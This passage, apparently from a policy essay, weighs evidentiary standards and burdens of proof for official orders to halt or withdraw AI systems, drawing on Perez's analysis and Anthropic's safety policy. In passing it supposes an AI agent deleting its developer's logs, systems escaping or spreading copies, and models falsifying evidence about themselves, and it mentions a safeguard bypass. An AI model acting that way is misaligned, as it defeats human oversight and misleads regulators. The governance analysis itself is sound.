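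A short order limits the damage from a mistake, but it also prevents less harm. If the danger is the same every day, a three-day halt does a tenth as much damage as a thirty-day halt and removes a tenth as much risk, so both should require the same strength of evidence. A lower standard for a short initial order makes sense if the danger is greatest in the first hours, as when copies of the system are spreading, or if officials expect much better evidence within days. Neither is true of a long-running disagreement about a developer's safeguards.

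Opponents of a low standard can reply that temporary orders tend to last, as American national emergencies do, and that court review can take months. Even after a three-day halt, customers who switched to a competitor may not come back. A low standard also leads to many mistakes. If officials acted whenever the risk of harm reached 10 per cent, about nine in ten of the orders issued at exactly 10 per cent would stop a system that would have done no harm. An official who needs little evidence can also use the threat of a halt to get concessions on other matters.

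The lower standard, reasonable grounds, is better for isolating a copy or blocking one use, because those measures are narrow and easy to reverse. Withdrawing a widely used model should normally require the higher standard from the start, because restoring the model later would not make up for treatment that hospital patients missed while it was unavailable. A reasonable exception would let officials withdraw a model for one day on the lower standard if its copies were already spreading through the developer's own service.

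On this scale, the bypass of Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026 would have justified demanding evidence and probably blocking some hacking-related requests. To have the model withdrawn, the Commerce Department would have had to show that the bypass probably gave attackers much more help than other public models did. Anthropic's later tests suggested that it did not.

### Who must prove what when the developer has the evidence?

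The developer usually knows most about a model and also has the most to lose from a halt. Perez calls this the "epistemic conundrum of AI", and finds that many laws make it worse by letting the regulated company judge whether the trigger has been met. Perez identifies only two risk-based triggers that do not depend on the company's judgement. One, in a South Korean law, covers imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The other, in a transitional rule in Vietnam, lets the authorities decide for themselves whether a system risks serious harm.

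Making a developer prove that its system is safe may suit a licence required before release, but it would be a dangerous rule for halts. Because no test can prove safety, officials could stop any model they disliked.

Lawyers distinguish the duty to produce evidence from the duty to persuade the decision-maker. A halt law could leave the duty to persuade with the government but require the developer to produce the evidence that only it holds, including logs, test results and access to the model. If the developer refused, officials could assume that the missing evidence would have supported the halt. They should not assume this if the developer had kept proper logs and its AI agent had deleted them. But the deletion would itself be evidence of danger, so a halt might be justified even though the developer had done nothing wrong.

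After a confirmed escape, the developer should have to persuade officials that its repair works before the system restarts. This is fairer than asking the developer to prove that the system is safe in general, because testers can check a specific repair. The Federal Aviation Administration handled the Boeing 737 MAX's return to service in much the same way.

Officials also need evidence from outside the company. Perez wants independent evaluators to have enforceable rights to inspect models and test procedures, challenge the developer's findings and get answers from the regulator. If a hospital or other user supplied credible evidence of danger, the regulator would have to evaluate the system and give a reasoned decision within a fixed time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, with the same access as employees and a right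 to publish. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to this, but Perez objects that the evaluators' rights would be based on contracts instead of law.

Independent access will matter more as AI systems produce more of the evidence about themselves. In its safety policy, Anthropic anticipates systems that do much of the research behind its risk assessments and may also be good at obscuring evidence. It calls for very high evidentiary standards in response. Perez rightly considers that inadequate, because a higher standard of proof does not help if the system has falsified the evidence.

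Some researchers propose processors that stop working unless somebody regularly renews their authorisation. The developer would then have to justify keeping a system running, instead of officials having to justify stopping it. Perez points out that this only works if the right person decides on the renewal and has good evidence. A late approval could also shut a system down by accident.

The hosting company in the copied-agent example should have a lighter duty than the developer. It knows who rented the server and can preserve the machine's memory, but it has no training records or test results. Officials should not hold that lack of evidence against it.
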